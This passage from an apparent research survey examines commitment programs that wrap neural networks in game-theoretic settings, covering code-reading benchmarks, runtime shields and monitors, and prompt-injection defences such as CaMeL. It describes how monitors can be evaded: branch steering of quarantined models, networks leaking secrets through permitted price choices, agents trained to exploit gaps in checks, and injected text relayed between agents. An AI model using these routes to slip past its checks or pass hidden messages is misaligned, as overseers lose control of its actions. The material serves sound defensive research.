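Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them involve chance. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. In the masked version, the researchers removed comments and replaced class names, which often give away the strategy. In the obfuscated version, they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string.

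| | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering at once | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The best models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they were clearly following the logic of the code. The test did not include deliberately misleading names or comments, so it does not show how the models would handle them.

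With 88.0% accuracy, o4-mini misclassified about 29 of the 239 programs. How much someone can rely on such a model depends partly on how many of the programs they meet are cooperative. Suppose a model misclassifies 12% of cooperative programs and 12% of the others. If only 10 out of 100 programs are cooperative, it will accept about 9 of those 10, but also about 11 of the other 90, so more than half the programs it accepts will defect. If half of all programs are cooperative, only 12% of those it accepts will defect. A company that makes thousands of small trades might absorb losses at that rate, but staking a single large deal on the model's judgment would be reckless.

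The average also understates the danger from a cheat who knows which model will read their program, since they can test drafts on that model and submit one it misjudges. If the model classified 12% of defecting drafts as cooperative, and the errors were independent, the cheat would need about eight attempts on average. The test was also relatively easy. It covered only behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator, which is little guide to how a program will treat another program that reads it in turn.

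These scores belong to 2025 models, and current models are much more capable. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports a far better result on a different test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 strategy programs, and independent readers given a plain-language description of each program correctly predicted its move in all 755 sampled situations. The strategy language allows only fixed or random choices based on the visible state of the game, so the programs could not respond to another program's text. This suggests that restricting the language may improve legibility as much as using a better reader, but the restriction rules out the conditional commitments that make program games useful.

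### Reading and responding

A model that reads code well can also adapt to it. Lin and colleagues have a language model revise one agent's program in response to the other's, then do the same for the other agent. They report success in several coordination games and in a foraging task that requires cooperation. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so neither has much reason to write a misleading program.

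Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, go back to learning with numbers instead of text. Each player i chooses a single number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other.

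Suppose both start at θ = 0, so each cooperates half the time, and use the payoffs from the first section (5, 3, 1 and 0). If player 1 raises its number slightly, it becomes more likely to cooperate. This costs it 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, or 1.5 on average. But player 2 also becomes more likely to cooperate, by γ times as much. Player 2's cooperation is worth 3 to player 1 when player 1 cooperates and 4 when it defects, or 3.5 on average. Raising the number therefore pays if 3.5γ > 1.5, which means γ > 3/7. In general, with T, R, P and S as in the first section, the threshold is

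γ\* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

Below the threshold, selfish learning that starts near the midpoint drifts towards defection, and above it towards cooperation. Simulations of four games closely matched the formula.

But passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a stable agreement. With γ = 0.7, cooperation is attractive near the midpoint, but if both players reach the maximum of 5, either can gain by dropping to −4.7. The player that drops then cooperates only 23% of the time, while the other still cooperates 85% of the time, and the first player's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.96. With γ = 1.5, the other player's response is strong enough to make dropping unprofitable.

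Todorov and colleagues also replaced the formula with a small neural network and let learning adjust the coupling itself. Players that started with a strong enough coupling reached cooperation, but those that started with none did not reliably find it. Hutter's plain learners had a similar problem, and also lost cooperation when they started close to it. In both studies, selfish learning alone was a poor way to discover a conditional commitment, which is a reason to write the condition into the program. The 2026 model does wrap a fixed formula around a learned number, but it assumes each player can see the other's number and nobody can tamper with the coupling.

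Glass draws nearly the opposite conclusion about programs. He argues that a program that works by sending the counterpart's code to an AI model and acting on the summary is "vestigial", because the model does all the substantive reasoning. His experiment therefore replaces the code with short strategy documents in plain English. Claude Opus 4.6 reads two of them and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money with the second or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, every strategy except the unconditional sharer kept the money when facing the unconditional taker, while most of the conditional strategies shared with each other.

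This approach tolerates differences in wording, but a misreading can lead to large losses. In Glass's scoring, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a cooperative player that others misjudge loses far more than one that is occasionally too generous. The argument also leaves out that a program can limit the effect of the model's answer. In Wyse and colleagues' experiment, the judge's answer could trigger the transfer of at most one chip, much as the trading program's price limits restrict the losses from a bad forecast.

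A strategy written in plain English can also leave the decision to the model that interprets it. One of Glass's strategies, Mirror, shares with another player only if that player would share with it. Two copies of Mirror therefore face the same ambiguity as the two imitators in the first section. Claude decided that they would share, but another model could have decided from the same text that they would not.

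## When does the text of the program settle what the agent will do?

Glass calls a program "vestigial" if it merely acts on a model's summary, and this objection applies to some degree to every commitment program that calls a network. Even if such a program is short, clear and honestly published, it can leave the important decision to a network that nobody can read. A counterpart therefore needs a way to tell which parts of the agent's behaviour follow from the text alone.

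### A test over all functions

Treat the commitment program as a text W with an empty slot, and the learned component as a function f that fills it. The type of f fixes what it takes in and what it returns. For example, `price_network` takes an item and returns a number. Write W[f] for the completed program and F for the set of all functions of the right type. The text then permits the behaviours

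{ W[f] : f in F },

and it guarantees a property exactly when every W[f] in this set has that property.

The test ranges over all functions because a counterpart who can't read the network doesn't know which one it faces. A single f that breaks a property shows that the text doesn't guarantee it. Even though F is usually infinite, you can often prove a guarantee just by closely reading the lines that handle f's output.

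This test adapts a standard idea from program verification and is not an established definition in game theory. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) studies partial programs, which run only when linked with other code, called a context. A partial program "robustly satisfies" a property if it has the property when linked with any context, including one written by an attacker. Here the commitment program is the partial program and the network is the context. The test assumes that f only takes inputs and returns outputs, but some contexts can do more. For example, a malicious application that shares memory with a program may be able to read or overwrite the program's data.

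A mathematical function also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, unlike a network that remembers earlier calls or chooses at random. The test can cover these networks if f takes the history of calls and a random number as extra inputs.

### Three programs compared

The exact-copy program has no slot, so the set contains one behaviour, and the text settles the action against every counterpart.

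The next program, a variant of the earlier one that called `trust_network`, looks just as simple:

```
if network_approves(counterpart_program):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The agent always cooperates if f approves every program and always defects if f rejects every program. For any list of counterpart programs, some f approves exactly those on the list. The text is therefore compatible with every way of dividing counterparts into those the agent cooperates with and those it defects against, including cooperation with everyone except the person reading it. The text guarantees only that the agent will either cooperate or defect, which is true of any player in the game.

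The name `network_approves` makes this easy to miss, because it suggests that the network judges sensibly but doesn't constrain its judgement. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, a counterpart who relies only on this text can guarantee itself a payoff of at most 1, by defecting. It could guarantee the same payoff against an agent that published nothing.

Adding a written condition helps, but its wording determines whether it protects the owner or the counterpart. Suppose the agent cooperates only if the counterpart is on a published list *and* the network approves. The owner then knows that the agent will never cooperate with an unlisted program, but a listed counterpart still has no assurance of cooperation. If "and" becomes "or", every listed counterpart can count on cooperation, but the agent will also cooperate with any unlisted cheat that the network wrongly approves.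 *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends the first arrangement for a different problem, evaluating self-improving agents, so that a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. That arrangement suits an owner who fears mistaken approvals, but a commitment meant to persuade a counterpart needs a condition that the network can't veto.

The text settles more about the trading agent from the first section, since a listed buyer gets a price from 40 to 60 for every f that returns a number. It doesn't settle the exact price or even a narrower range, because for any price from 40 to 60, f could be a network that always returns that price.

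The trading program also guarantees that two listed buyers who ask for the same item get the same price, provided the network has no memory and no other source of information. This is because the program passes the network only the item, without the buyer's program. The guarantee is a property of pairs of runs, which Abate and colleagues would class as a "hyperproperty". It depends on what the program passes to the network, rather than on how it uses the output. A buyer who worries about price discrimination therefore needs to check the inputs to the call as well as the price limits.

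### Counting the open choices

One rough measure of what the text leaves open is the number of ways the network could answer. If a call has k possible answers and the program makes n calls, the network can select among up to kⁿ sequences. Taking the logarithm to base 2 expresses this in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice:

open choice = n × log₂ k bits.

Suppose the trading agent rounds its prices to whole numbers. There are 21 whole numbers from 40 to 60, so over ten rounds the network can choose among 21¹⁰ (about 16.7 trillion) price sequences. That is about 44 bits, enough to encode any nine-letter word.

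| Program | What the text guarantees | Open choice over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The action against every counterpart | 0 bits |
| Network approves | Only that the agent cooperates or defects | Up to 10 bits |
| Trading agent, listed buyer | A price from 40 to 60 | Up to 44 bits |

These are upper limits. If the trading network has no memory and a buyer asks for the same item ten times, the network can only repeat one price, which leaves 21 possible sequences instead of 16.7 trillion.

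The count also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. The trading network has over four times as many bits as the approving network, but a buyer who values each item at 70 gains from every trade whatever the network chooses. The approving network has one bit per round, and that bit decides whether a cooperative counterpart gets 3 or 0. A counterpart should therefore look first at the worst outcome the text permits, then use the count to judge how much room the network has for subtler behavior, such as passing messages through its prices.

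Designers can often reduce the count with little loss. If the agent may charge only 40, 50 or 60, ten rounds leave about 16 bits undetermined. The agent can then set its price less precisely, but the guaranteed range stays the same.

### Simple programs that override complex ones

Long before anyone proposed commitment programs for neural networks, engineers faced a similar problem in aircraft and medical devices, where failure could kill someone. They wanted to use components too complicated to verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the solution with an example in which a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slower one, BubbleSort, has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order. If the result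 is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the items instead.

The output is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha uses different words for the all-functions test, calling the system "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", including a human doing the sorting.

Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the answer before using it. In a flight controller, it is often possible to check whether a command would leave the aircraft in a state from which a simpler controller could recover, even though there may be no way to tell whether the command is the best one. The Simplex architecture rejects commands that fail this check and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the well-understood control laws of the Boeing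 747, can handle. The backup can be very basic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system whose backup is a predefined roll and pull.

The original design needs a backup controller that is provably safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, one untrusted controller proposes a command and another extends it into a full plan that should end somewhere safe, such as a car stopped at the side of the road. A decision module then checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

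Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs. The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it. In one simulation, neural networks controlled 15 F-16 aircraft as they flew across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided without the checks, but all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart when the checks were on.

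The theorem holds for any controller, provided the model of the aircraft is accurate, the initial plan is safe, and the decision module accepts only safe plans. Sha's design makes similar assumptions and also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or stop it from running on time.

### Shields for learning agents

Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

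In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds at the highest inflow would add 6 litres. The shield has to intervene while the level is still safe, because an open valve may not close in time to prevent an overflow.

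An algorithm calculates such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid breaking the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rules and that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, it could lead to a violation. Both results hold for any learning algorithm, but they depend on the model being accurate. If 3 litres per second could flow in, an agent that opened the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank.

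The trading agent's price limit is a very small shield. It needs no model of the world because the price is the program's own output, so the text can guarantee that the agent charges at most 60. A guarantee that the goods arrive undamaged would need a model, because it would depend on assumptions about the courier and the weather. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that a proof can be correct about a model that is wrong about the world, for instance because a vision system left out a pedestrian.

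In a strategic setting, the environment includes the counterpart. A shield can account for the counterpart without predicting what it will do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for an agent that must avoid capture by an adversary, and assumes that the adversary always makes the most dangerous move. The minimax values in the folk theorems rest on the same worst-case assumption.

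Absolute safety is often too strict a requirement, so other recent work allows a small risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when the permitted risk is above zero, a shield can't always be both safe and fully permissive. In their example, the agent lands in one of two places with equal probability, and in each it can act safely or cause a disaster. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 50%, so an agent that would cause a disaster in only one of the places is allowed, but one that would do so in both is not. When the agent makes a dangerous choice in one place, the shield can't determine whether the agent breaks the rule, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other place.

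In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) have the agent state in advance how it will divide its permitted risk among the possible next situations. In the two-place example, it could assign the whole allowance to the first place, and the shield would then allow only safe behaviour in the second. Their method also works without exact knowledge of the environment. It estimates a range for each unknown probability from samples and protects against the worst case within those ranges. The guarantee then holds with a stated level of confidence, because there is a small chance that the true probabilities lie outside the ranges.

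Some shields rely on learned components. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a trained "critic" estimates risk. Such a shield fails the all-functions test if the critic counts as part of f. The same would be true of a commitment program that used a second network to approve the first one's decisions.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks every action that a language-model agent tries to take with an outside tool. For example, an airline agent may cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A monitor blocks calls that break the rules, whatever the model intended. Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents committed no violations, whereas other methods left some in every set of tasks. The absence of violations follows almost directly from the design, because the monitor blocks anything that would count as one. Writing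 the right rules is harder. He, Desai and colleagues had a language model draft them and checked the drafts by hand, but still found errors and omissions when they later audited the results.

### Is the test too strict?

F contains many functions no sensible developer would train, such as one that approves a program only if its length is a prime number. A counterpart might reasonably object that it doesn't need protection from all of them. People rely on doctors and bridges without a proof covering every conceivable failure.

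One reply is to replace F with a smaller set G, such as the functions that never price a standard item above 50. The text then guarantees more, but only if the real network belongs to G. Someone may be able to prove mathematically that a small network does. Zheng and colleagues report that such proofs face severe scaling problems when applied directly to large models.

Testing provides weaker evidence. If a network passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the word "guarantee" for similar probability bounds. But the 0.1% applies only if real cases resemble the tests, and they may not if a counterpart searches for inputs the network misjudges. Zheng and colleagues also insist that a threshold estimated from testing is empirical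 evidence, not a formal guarantee.

If the owner retrains the network, the old tests may no longer apply, but a property that held for every f still holds.

The program's text and the network's record work well together. Suppose a buyer values an item at 50 and must agree to the trade before seeing the price. The text alone permits a loss of up to 10, so it doesn't justify buying. If reliable records show that the network's average price for similar items is 46, the buyer can expect to gain 4. The test allows the buyer to rely on those records, and it shows that the buyer would lose at most 10 if they turned out to be worthless. Without the written limit, one extreme price could wipe out the gains from many successful trades.

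### What tighter programs can't express

A program can easily guarantee safety by doing nothing useful. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could keep its system safe by rejecting every new plan. Similarly, a trading program that always returned "no deal" would never overcharge anyone.

Suppose the trading agent sells two kinds of item:

| | Cost to the seller | Value to the buyer |
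|---|---|---|
| Plain item | 35 | 45 |
| Fine item | 52 | 70 |

A fixed price of 50 would leave the network no choice, but the buyer would lose 5 on a plain item and the seller would lose 2 on a fine one. No single price works for both items. With a range of 40 to 60, the network could charge 42 for plain items and 58 for fine ones, and both the buyer and the seller would gain. But the text would also let the network charge 60 for a plain item, and the buyer would then lose 15.

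The owner could instead write two ranges, 40 to 45 for plain items and 52 to 60 for fine ones. Neither side could then lose on either kind. This works only if the program can tell the items apart without the network, perhaps from a certificate. If the network sorted the items, it could label a plain one as fine. The owner must also foresee every kind of item worth selling, and each new rule makes the program longer and harder to read.

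Soteria's results show that restrictions can reduce task completion, but do so least when they come with guidance about what to do instead. On a set of long office-type tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without restrictions and 18.6% under Soteria. Many of the unrestricted successes broke a rule, though, and excluding them lowers the unrestricted rate to 11.6%. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised completion from 64% to 88% because it also gives the agent a checked plan to follow.

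Promises to act are harder to express than promises to refrain, because a monitor can stop an agent from shipping the wrong goods but can't make it ship the right ones. He and colleagues encountered this problem with a rule that an agent must reread each file after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce it, so their system, Soteria, checks in advance that the plan includes the rereading and checks at the end for unmet obligations. A commitment program that promises delivery would need a written fallback, such as an automatic refund, that runs if the network does nothing.

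Leskelä doubts, because of the same trade-off, that simple automatic devices could express most of the interesting contracts, and adds that such devices are better suited to destructive threats than to voluntary trade. A threat may need only a trigger and a response, whereas a trade contract may have to cover quality, timing and what happens if something goes wrong. If agents could make only their simplest programs credible, they might find it easier to threaten each other than to trade. Even a simple trigger can fire at the wrong moment. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather nearly caused mistaken nuclear launches. The more completely a program's text settles the agent's response, the more important it is that its author anticipated the situations in which it will run.

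## How can learned components undermine a program that runs as written?

Suppose the published program is the one running and the computer follows every line of it. A network can still influence the outcome by a route that the text seems to rule out. This is leakage, and it can arise in at least five ways:

- A network evaluates a condition.
- The agreement leaves a choice open.
- A network has shaped one of the program's inputs.
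- An output doubles as a message.
- Training has adapted the network to the program's gaps.

Checking the program against every answer a network could give, as in the previous section, exposes some of this leakage, but the reader first has to know which values come from a network and what they can affect.

### When a network decides whether the promise applies

Suppose the trading agent's owner promises refunds for goods that arrive damaged:

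```
if damage_network(photos) == "damaged":
    refund(price)
```

If the network never outputs "damaged", the agent never pays a refund, even though it follows its program. The same problem affects a promise to cooperate "as long as the other side has complied" if a network determines compliance.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. One model writes the whole program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. As the program runs, another model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and its answers select the branches. Text on the screen can't add a new action, but someone who fools the second model can choose among the actions already in the program. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They designed attacks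 that exposed weaknesses in both defences they considered: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking an independent model for a second opinion.

A condition that no network controls is safer. The owner could refund any item that the courier scans as returned within 14 days, minus a fee of 5. The buyer then decides whether to claim the refund and can't lose more than 5 on a purchase. This costs the seller money, because some buyers will return undamaged goods.

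If only a network can judge the condition, the program also needs a safe default for missing or unexpected answers. In the code above, "unsure" and "Damaged" with a capital letter both result in no refund. A check "fails open" if a fault lets the action through and "fails closed" if a fault blocks it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes an agent whose check on approved recipients never took effect for emails. None of the reported attack rates depended on that check, so they did not reveal the fault.

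A default may protect only one side, like the "and" and "or" conditions in the previous section. A program that refunds the buyer whenever the network gives no answer protects an honest buyer, but a dishonest one could send an unreadable photo to get a refund.

### Keeping the letter of the agreement

A network can also satisfy every commitment in the program and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the program commits to a price from 40 to 60 and delivery within 30 days, and lets the network choose the exact price and day. The item is seasonal, worth 70 to the buyer today and losing 1 in value each day. If the network charges 60 and delivers on day 30, the buyer pays 60 for something worth 40.

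Economists would call this agreement an incomplete contract, because it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. The paper compares them to the reward functions that developers use to train AI, which also unavoidably omit some of what people want. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar comparison and adds that real applications have too many possible situations to specify them all.

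A commitment program can only refer to things it can check, so it can't promise goods in "good condition" unless some measurement stands in for that. If training rewards the network for profit, the network may learn to satisfy the measurement while shipping poor goods.

Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts and customs fill them. The 2018 paper proposes building AI that can connect an incomplete contract to this outside structure, much as people do. That might make the agent behave better, but it wouldn't reassure a counterpart who can't read the network, because the network would be interpreting those customs.

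A more limited remedy is a written rule that removes the gain from a harmful choice. If the program deducts 1 from the price for each day of delay, a buyer whose item arrives d days late pays 60 − d for something worth 70 − d, and so always gains 10. The network can still deliver late, but the seller now bears the cost. This rule covers only delay, and careless packaging would need another. The right to return the item is less precise but also covers problems nobody listed, because it lets the buyer decide in cases the program doesn't cover.

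### Relying on what a network has written

The trading program reads its list of approved counterparts from a file called `accepted_programs`. If the owner has a language model update that file every night based on customer complaints, the model decides who counts as a listed buyer, even though the line that reads the file calls no neural network. Every guarantee to listed buyers then depends on the model.

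Sometimes the network supplies the wrong information without anyone intending it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening when one agent asked another for data about a particular machine and period. The second agent couldn't find the data, so it returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The first agent's program was written before the reply arrived, and it could carry on as if this were the data requested. In the trading example, last month's market price could replace this week's in the same way.

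The program could require a date with every price and compare it with the date it requested. But if a network fills in the date too, this check catches a price from the wrong date only when the network reports that date correctly. The program needs a record of where each value came from.

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. A value computed from x and y gets the label

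label(x) ⊔ label(y),

which is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and secret if either is secret. Written policies then state which labels each action accepts. For example, a policy could allow only trusted data to change `accepted_programs`. This would block the nightly update, since the language model's output is untrusted.

A strict policy of this kind would also make the price network useless, because its guess is untrusted and the price stays untrusted even after the program clips it to between 40 and 60. The program therefore needs a way to accept some untrusted values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adds an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted. In one of the paper's examples, a model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses the category. With n categories, the sender can influence the program by at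 most log₂ n bits, or 2 bits for four categories.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), has an optional exemption for such small values. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a particular run whether an exempted value was harmless. With an explicit `endorse`, a counterpart can at least see where untrusted data enters the program.

### Messages in permitted outputs

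Prices can also carry private information. Suppose the seller's price network has data showing that its owner urgently needs cash. It could reveal this to the buyer's network through small differences in price, and the buyer's network could then hold out for a better deal, even though every price would still be within the published range.

Butler Lampson described the general problem in 1973, using the example of a service that handles a customer's confidential data and sends the service's owner a copy of the bill. The exact amount on the bill could encode some of the data. Lampson advised closing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much information they can carry.

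Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the number of bits a channel can carry may not limit the harm if both ends are capable learned agents. An ordinary program would not normally single out the most damaging part of a customer's record to leak, but two strategic agents may both recognise which fact matters most and can then use the whole channel to send it.

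Restricting the trading agent to prices of 40, 50 and 60, as in the previous section, would therefore help little here, because the seller's network needs just one bit to indicate whether its owner is desperate. According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity limits the harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two agents lack the shared knowledge to single out a damaging fact.
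- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact.

The last condition is hard to meet when the damaging fact is a yes or no, because the channel then has to be almost completely closed.

Keeping the secret from the network is more reliable. A price network that never receives information about its owner's finances can't reveal them. Designers can also limit the network's control over the output. In Lampson's example, the customer could write the bill and the service's owner could accept or reject it. The trading program could calculate prices from a published formula and let the network only accept or decline each trade, although that choice could still leak up to one bit per trade.

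Small typed outputs help with the related problem of prompt injection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) restricts a model that reads untrusted text to passing on simple types of data, such as whole numbers, rather than free text. A number can't contain a written instruction for another model to obey, but it can still carry a message between two networks that interpret it in the same way.

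### Training around the program

If a network trains with the program in place, it may learn to exploit gaps in the program's limits without anyone intending it. Suppose the network sets both a price and a delivery fee, but the program limits only the price. Training that rewards profit will favour shifting charges from the price to the fee. A buyer might then pay a price of 60 and a fee of 15, a total of 75 that the limit appeared to rule out.

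*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. Some common algorithms produced agents that ignored the changes completely, while others produced agents that tried, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lowered their reward. Developers can therefore make this avoidance less likely by choosing a suitable algorithm.

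What the network learns depends partly on which action training credits with the result. Suppose the network proposes a price of 75 and the program charges the buyer 60. If training credits the 60, the network learns about the market but not about the program's limit. If training credits the 75, the network also learns how the program treats its proposals, and can come to favour those the program leaves unchanged.

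Neither method would prevent the high delivery fee, because the program doesn't change the fee and high fees are profitable. The program has to limit the total payment instead. Developers could also train the network before adding the program and then stop its training, so that it can't adapt to that program's gaps. The network might then work less well within the limits, because it wasn't trained with them. Developers can't keep the checks secret, because the counterpart has to be able to read them.

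### CaMeL, a program that tracks its data

CaMeL is the best-known system that combines several of these ideas. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It protects AI assistants against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and the assistant obeys them.

The design builds on a proposal from 2023 by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. In simplified form, CaMeL handles the request like this:

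```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes this program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the email but can't use any tools.
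3. The interpreter records that `address` came from `email`, and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a written policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it can ask for approval.

A malicious email can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter also records that the address came from an untrusted source, so it can stop the message.

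Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and a set of attacks hidden in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate under its strict policy as 67%. Later tests by other teams gave lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

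Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policies separately from that of the two-model design. They ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models, and their own agent, Randori, with three.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 |
| Randori | 2 of 1,296 | 103 of 144 |

Most attacks failed even without the policies, which stopped the few that remained but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program for that task would not normally contain. For example, a program that only summarises recent payments has no payment step for an attacker to misuse.

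CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

The loss in completed tasks may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a different benchmark, with several agents working together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that use a screen. Their plans needed about 40 branches on average, versus about 4 for AgentDojo, and the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

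Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who face constant approval requests may stop reading them.

### What the labels miss

Labels can fail to follow information that moves indirectly. Suppose the seller's cost is secret:

```
cheap = True
if cost > 40:
    cheap = False
```

If the cost is 35, the last line never runs. A system that updates labels only when a line runs will leave `cheap` marked as public, even though its value reveals that the cost is at most 40. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, and security researchers have known about the general problem for decades.

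CaMeL can also leak information when it retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal much more. The retry loop is outside the interpreter and carries no labels. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers acknowledge this channel and try to limit it by censoring what passes from one attempt to the next. Tallam and Miller add that how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs and how long a program takes can all depend on secrets. They suggest capping loops, handling success and failure alike, and padding running times.

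Garby and colleagues' own solution is a small programming language with a proof, which a computer has checked, that labels follow every flow of information within it. If two runs differ only in their secrets and both are certain to finish, an observer of the public outputs will see exactly the same probabilities in each. If the runs might not finish, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most

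(d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where d₁ and d₂ are the runs' chances of never finishing. With chances of 2% and 4%, the difference is at most 3%. The theorem doesn't cover timing.

Several other systems from 2026 extend CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before it takes any action. Their system converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests the map against rules about order and completion. A trading agent could use a rule such as

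AG( paid → AF( shipped or refunded ) ),

which requires every path that includes a payment to lead eventually to shipment or a refund. If some path breaks the rule, the system returns it as a counterexample and the model rewrites the program. This check doesn't depend on what any network answers when the program runs, because it covers every branch. It can reject some safe programs, though, because it simplifies loops.

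Peters-Gill and colleagues studied CaMeL agents that give each other instructions. One agent may correctly treat a stranger's text as data, then include it in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as an instruction from its user. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. Two trading agents would need similar rules for their messages, because their exchange can be unsafe even if each agent's program is safe.

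### When the agent's own network is the threat

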